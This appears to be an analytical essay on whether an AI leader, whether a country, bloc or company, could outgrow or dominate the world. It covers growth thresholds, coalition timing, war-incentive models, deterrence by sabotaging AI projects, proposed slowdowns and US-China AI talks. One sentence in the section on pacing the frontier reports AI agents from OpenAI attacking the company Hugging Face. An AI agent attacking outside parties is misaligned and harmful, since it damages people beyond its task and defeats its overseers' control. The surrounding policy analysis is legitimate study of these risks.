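
### Outgrowing the world without fighting

A reader of the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested using economic size to set an upper limit on the lead needed for domination. An actor with more than half of world output could probably win by brute force, and cleverer methods, such as persuasion, would require a smaller share. In an August 2025 article for Forethought, Davidson treats the same threshold as the point from which a leader could grow to dominance without attacking anyone.

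Davidson's argument starts with faster-than-exponential growth. Today people are the scarce input, and an economy cannot quickly produce more of them. Once AI and robots can do mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more of them, and the extra labour produces more output to invest. Davidson says that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for the largest economy to end up with nearly all of it. He thinks doubling in weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

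Because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy, a leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share cannot itself rise eightfold, but it would reach 73 per cent if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain began with a much smaller share and never came near half, so its rise shows how fast a leader can gain, but not that a leader can pass half.

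The margin above half matters too. The table applies the hyperbolic growth law to a leading bloc and the rest of the world, with no copying or trade between them.

| Bloc's starting share of world output | Growth of the bloc before it has 90 per cent | Growth of the rest over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 52 per cent | 96-fold | 11.6-fold |
| 60 per cent | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 70 per cent | 6-fold | 1.6-fold |

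A bloc that started with a bare majority would have to grow almost a hundredfold, at an accelerating rate, before it dominated, and by then the rest of the world would be more than ten times richer. Under the same growth law, a bloc that started with 70 per cent would dominate after growing sixfold.

Davidson also considers a leader that cuts off trade, which would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. In his example, the United States has more than half of world output when it stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third. The United States keeps its majority and goes on to outgrow the others. Recovering the lost output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is nineteen months if output doubles every year and eleven days if it doubles every week. At the present pace of about one doubling every 30 years, it would take nearly half a century. A leader could also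 reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate terms that still let it outgrow its partners.

The example assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. A leader with 60 per cent of world output keeps its majority only if the share of its output that survives is more than two-thirds of the share that survives elsewhere. If its output fell to a sixth of its former level while everyone else's fell to a third, the leader would be the smaller party. Losses that uneven are quite possible for a country whose lead depends on imported chips and machines.

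Davidson thinks the strongest objection is diffusion of the leader's technology, which its own companies have reason to continue. He concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted lower output for a while, was well coordinated internally and tried hard to stop its technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an effort by the United States and its allies to exclude authoritarian countries. He does not know whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output, and he deliberately leaves out military intervention by countries that saw what was happening.

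Seizing solar energy in space might enlarge a lead as well as make it permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of the energy in space or only 60 per cent. If it could take only 60 per cent, the race for space would preserve its lead without enlarging it.

### Davidson's company case

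A decisive lead would be much harder for a single company to reach. Davidson imagines one that first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. It would soon control nearly all the world's AI labour, but AI labour produces little without factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this physical capital. Davidson generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined.

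The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year after the arrival of human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. To reach it within a two-year monopoly, the company would have to double its capital about every twelve weeks. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital does not grow. If it grew by 28 per cent during the nine months, it would match the company's capital even if the company's doubled every month.

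Davidson later added that the relevant AI would exist after a software intelligence explosion and could design much faster-growing machinery. He now finds the case more plausible but still unlikely. Assuming $1 trillion is also less generous than it was in 2025, because Anthropic alone has since committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. But that money buys the use of chips and data centres over many years, and these cannot build copies of themselves. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it acquired an industrial base of military importance.

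### How fast economies might grow

The economic route requires much faster growth, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists doubt even human-level AI would accelerate growth much. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. With that addition, an economy otherwise growing at 2 per cent a year would still need more than 30 years to double.

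*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an earlier RAND study, compares two extreme futures in simulations from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers completely, and firms can create more agents by buying computing power. Growth with agents averages 4 to 6 per cent a year, which is 3.8 percentage points faster than with tools. A few runs with explosive growth pull up this average difference, and the median difference is 2.6 points. By 2045 the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large.

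These figures compare two futures of one economy, but they can also be used to test roughly whether a leader would reach half of world output. Suppose the United States started with a quarter of world output and used agents for all twenty years, while every other country had only tools. The 3.6-fold difference would raise its share to about 55 per cent, just past the threshold. The median difference in growth would raise it to only about 36 per cent. Both results assume that other countries go without agents for two decades, although they now trail the frontier in AI models by months.

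Sytsma intended the agent scenario as an upper bound, since it assumes that AI is safe, replaces human labour perfectly and meets no political resistance. It may not be a true bound, because he kept the difficulty of research at its historical level and noted that advanced AI might change it. He also found that agents add little to growth when they make up 10 to 50 per cent of researchers, but that when they make up more than 90 per cent, growth by 2045 is over 15 percentage points faster than with tools. A country that fully automated research could therefore pull away suddenly from one that had automated only half of it.

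### How slowly industrialisation spread

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but according to Kokotajlo, spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints and skills abroad. The gains still reached some places far sooner than others. Average income in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali around 1800, and is about 25 times that in Mali today. The 1800 figure for Mali is an estimate from neighbouring regions.

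New technologies now arrive in poor countries sooner, but people there take longer to use them widely. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, while smartphones took about fifteen years to reach half the population of sub-Saharan Africa. AI that works through robots and factories could spread more slowly still. A robot that costs $40,000 a year saves money where a worker earns $60,000, but not where a worker earns $3,000. It also needs reliable electricity and people who can repair it.

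Diffusion of AI protects poor countries much less than it protects rivals that already have factories, chips and engineers. A leading bloc could outgrow most countries and still face a few that kept up. That is roughly what happened after the Industrial Revolution, when a handful of advanced powers took control of much of Africa and Asia while keeping one another in check.

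## Whether a coalition can form before the window closes

The industrial powers that kept one another in check had decades to make and remake their alliances, but an AI leader's rivals might have much less time. Whether they can form a coalition in time depends on how long the leader needs to outgrow all of them combined, and on how long they need to agree and act.

It is very hard to estimate how long a leader would take to outgrow a coalition of its followers. In the example of three followers that start at 80 per cent of the leader's level, it took almost nine years when growth was strongly hyperbolic and about eighty when growth was barely faster than exponential. A burst of AI self-improvement could leave far less time. In the earlier example of a burst, the leader outweighed all three followers together after three and a half months.

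### How long coalitions have taken

The table gives the time from the event that prompted each coalition to the agreement that created or completed it. Choosing that event requires judgement, and a different choice could change the time by years.

| Coalition | Prompting event | Agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Coalition against Napoleon | French defeat in Russia, December 1812 | Austria joins Russia, Prussia and Britain, August 1813 | 8 months |
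| France, Russia and Britain, facing Germany | Germany lets its treaty with Russia lapse, June 1890 | France and Russia ally, January 1894; Britain and Russia settle their disputes, August 1907 | 3½ and 17 years |
| Allies against the Axis | German invasion of Poland, September 1939 | Declaration by United Nations, January 1942 | 28 months |
| NATO, facing the Soviet Union | Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, February 1948 | Treaty signed, April 1949 | 13 months |
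| Chip export controls against China | American rules, October 2022 | Japanese rules take effect, July 2023; Dutch rules, September 2023 | 9½ and 11 months |

The chip controls show how fast governments can act together, but the leader organised them, so they are not a case of balancing. Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands to match its rules because their companies make much of the equipment used to produce advanced chips. The three governments reportedly reached an understanding by late January 2023, then spent months writing rules and bringing them into force. Only three governments had to agree, and Washington had leverage over the Dutch because their machines contain American parts.

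NATO is a poor guide to how weaker states would act against the strongest one, because its members balanced against the Soviet army in Europe with the world's largest economy on their side. The treaty also created little military force at first. A joint command began work only in April 1951, more than three years after the Communist takeover in Prague, and after the Korean War had alarmed the members.

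Napoleon's enemies formed a coalition quickly in 1813 because he had just lost most of his army. Five earlier coalitions against France had failed between 1792 and 1809, when France was at or near full strength.

In the hyperbolic example, followers that need a year to form a coalition must begin while they are 1.4 times as strong as the leader. If they need three years, as NATO did to set up its command, they must begin while they are 1.9 times as strong, when few governments would see an emergency. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

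A coalition of suppliers might form faster, because it would not have to match the leader's strength. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chips, memory and the machines that make them. Four governments could perhaps agree on that about as fast as three did in 2023. However, all four rely on the United States for their defence, so such a coalition seems much more plausible against China or a single company than against Washington.

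### The argument that balancing stops

Some scholars doubt that a coalition would form once the leader is far enough ahead. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) argues that nobody allied against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed because the American lead in military, economic and technological strength was too large and geography protected the country. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are far from the United States and closer to one another. If one of them armed heavily enough to challenge Washington, it would first alarm its neighbours, who could turn to Washington for help. *World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2008) argues more generally that balancing restrains a rising state only until it passes a certain threshold of power.

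The argument depends on what each follower gains by joining a coalition. A member pays for weapons and risks punishment by the leader, but every government benefits if the leader is restrained, including those that stayed out. Each follower would therefore prefer that the others restrain the leader. As the leader grows, joining becomes more expensive and dangerous and the coalition is less likely to succeed, until even a government that fears the leader does better by making terms with it.

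A leader could reach that point well before it outweighs everyone else. If it persuades one of the three followers in the hyperbolic example to stay neutral, the window closes after seven and a half years, fifteen months earlier than otherwise. If that follower joins the leader, the two of them outweigh the others from the first day, by 1.8 units to 1.6.

The evidence for a threshold comes largely from one case, the United States since 1991, and other explanations fit that case too. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) argued that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as strength. On his view, the United States faced no coalition because few governments expected it to attack them. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that European states often combined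 against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power, which cared more about markets than territory.

An AI leader that earns its money by selling abroad resembles a sea power, and followers might tolerate its lead even if it is large. They would have more reason to combine if the leader kept its best systems to itself and used them for weapons, but by then its lead could already be too large for a coalition to overcome.

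States can also balance without allies. Layne (1993), in *The Unipolar Illusion*, predicted that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. He was wrong about the date, but China's output, at market exchange rates, rose from about a ninth of America's in 1999 to a little under two thirds in 2024, because China grew faster than the leader. Under increasing returns the leader would grow faster, so other states could balance against it only through alliances.

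Alliances against a leading state have not worked reliably in the past. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, rival states allied against Qin several times, but their alliances fell apart, and Qin conquered the last rival state in 221 BC.

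### Why a closing window can cause conflict

A follower that doubts a coalition will form in time may act early and alone. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, some division of whatever they dispute should always suit both better than fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on a division is that a side that is growing stronger cannot commit to honouring it later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause this failure in several kinds of conflict.

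Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining periods. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 if it fought now, but only 0.2 if it waited. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 now or 0.05 later.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the declining side could gain only 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 by fighting, so the rising side has no reason to offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.15 to the declining side, so it fights.

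The table adds the rising side's result, assuming that war costs it the same amounts, and two other arrangements.

| Outcome | Declining side, first period | Declining side, second period | Declining side, total | Rising side, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Best available peace | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Peace with a binding promise | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
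| Peace with no shift in power | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Both sides would be better off not fighting if the rising side promised the declining side slightly more than 0.3 in the second period and kept that promise, but nothing would hold it to the promise once the second period came. If the declining side's chance of winning stayed at 0.7, it wouldn't need a promise, because it could get 0.65 in the second period by threatening to fight.

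Fairly small changes remove the reason to fight. The peace is worth at least 1.3 if the declining side's chance falls no lower than 0.35. It is also the better choice if a war now would cause the declining side losses of more than 0.25.

Nuclear weapons raise the expected losses from a war between the United States and China far above that level, so the model does not imply that China would go to war to stop an American lead in AI. It still implies that China would look for less destructive ways to keep its position from falling, such as sabotaging American AI projects, negotiating a limit on them, or copying American technology faster.

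The probabilities in the example are beliefs, and a follower may expect a steeper fall than actually occurs. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that China and Russia might expect a country with superintelligent AI to undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or start revolutions. Governments that believed this would have a motive to act even if no country were close to building it.

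A leader that expects its rivals to catch up may feel the same pressure, because it is then the declining side and gains from using its advantage early.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states rely on the threat of sabotage, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals disable the project. They could start with covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and physically attack only as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none has a reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation, and they recommend that governments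 make their red lines clear and build large data centres away from cities.

In terms of the worked example, sabotage keeps the declining side's chance from falling. One capable follower could also do it without a coalition, which matters if coalitions take a year to form and the window closes sooner.

Critics doubt that deterrence through threats of sabotage would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that threats of sabotage would be as clear or credible as nuclear threats. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to reveal enough, and spies do have many ways in through AI companies' staff and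 computer networks. But a company can hold back a finished model for months, and algorithms can improve without any new construction visible to satellites.

The leader would also recover quickly from physical damage if its suppliers kept delivering chips. Suppose an attack destroyed half of the leader's AI chips. If its stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, after a year it would have about 85 per cent of the chips it would have had without the attack. Rivals would therefore have to strike repeatedly, and each strike on the territory of a nuclear power could lead to a wider war.

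Cyberattacks carry less of that risk, but they may get harder as the lead grows. The best closed models are far better at hacking than any open-weight model, and a leader could use them to find and fix its own weaknesses before a follower exploits them. A follower that relied on sabotage might then have to use it early, which would make the threat of sabotage less stable than the nuclear threat, because a nuclear power with a secure second strike has no such reason to hurry.

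### A verified slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. It is a recommendation, unlike the project's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, and it deliberately assumes that governments follow the advice. In the scenario, the two countries make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so neither has to race out of fear of what the other is doing. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

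Transparency solves only part of the commitment problem. It lets a follower see where the leader stands today, but not what the leader will do next year. An agreement also has to ensure that neither side can gain much by breaking it before the other notices and responds. It would not have to freeze the balance of power, since in the worked example the declining side's chance of winning a war could fall as far as 0.35 without causing one.

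The plan's timing is difficult on its own assumptions. In the plan, candidates debate the policy in the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner carries it out after taking office in January 2029. That is about a year before superintelligence arrives in the scenario's version without a deal. Larsen's median estimate for that arrival is 2030, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it sooner. The Japanese and Dutch needed about a year to copy a set of export rules, and this agreement would require rivals to inspect each other's laboratories.

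Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks serious American regulation should come first, because China is more likely to accept rules that the US already applies at home. He expects people who favour a hard line on China to argue instead that the US cannot restrain its own companies until China does the same. He was encouraged that a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking that governments have the power to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

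### How large a lead is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a slower route in September. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face had shown how badly AI systems can go wrong. He wants developers to give independent evaluators access, then companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic can take only the first step on its own, and it committed to that step at once.

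Amodei also put a limit on the second step, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, supports chip restrictions and protections against distillation to achieve this. Anthropic had taken a similar position in May, when it wrote that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage.

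Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from the policies on offer that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". By that standard, no lead is ever large enough to allow slowing down, and "get ahead first" is always an argument against it.

Amodei hopes that slowing down would give safety work "an extra year or two". Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. If Chinese developers keep their present speed whatever the Americans do, American companies could stop for six and a half months, or run at half speed for thirteen, before the two sides are level. Either way, the delay would be six and a half months. To gain one to two years, American companies would need a lead roughly two to four times as large as today's. Even the nine-month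 lead that tighter restrictions could produce, according to the forecast, would be too small.

The calculation changes if Chinese progress depends on American models and chips, since a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader stops. At half their present speed, Chinese developers would need thirteen months to catch up, which is within Amodei's range. Controls on chips and distillation would therefore help a slowdown by widening the lead and reducing the speed at which China could close it alone. Nobody has measured that speed, and the answer to Qian's question depends on it as much as on the lead.

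Qian believes that fear drives most of the debate. She finds that few of the advantages people credit China with would matter during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips and memory. Its supposed wealth of data helps less now that developers use more of their computing power for the later stages of training. One estimate she cites puts that share at 55 per cent for OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024.

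The behaviour of some who warn loudest about China supports her. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Yet 80,000 Hours reports that he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming one. Fearon's model implies that a wider expected lead would worsen China's prospects and so strengthen its incentive to race or interfere. A lead built to make a slowdown safe could therefore make a mutual slowdown harder to negotiate.

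Rival American developers supported the plan. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself, and could set a good example from second place.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development was both infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would weaken the feedback loop that could close the window, giving both safety researchers and other countries more time. He still wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese negotiators would have to accept limits on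 the pace of AI from a government trying to keep China behind.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the American and Chinese governments have mostly been about accidents. On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Less than a week later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to the alerts and to a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

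Turning the agreement into an institution has taken longer. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). No report of a formal round of the dialogue had appeared by 4 December.

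Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. Beijing had threatened countermeasures, but its account of the meeting did not mention the chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the alert system.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he adds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the human-control agreement. TechRadar's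 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of these agreements limits how fast either side develops AI, so none deals with the shift in power that Fearon and Powell describe. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. An alert channel would still be useful because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and because a slowdown treaty would need something like it.

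Military contacts are further along. Officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November, and a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), US defence official Elbridge Colby says Washington seeks strategic stability and does not want regime change in Beijing, but he also insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. Such a statement may calm a rival for a while, but it cannot bind a later government with a much larger lead.

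Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.
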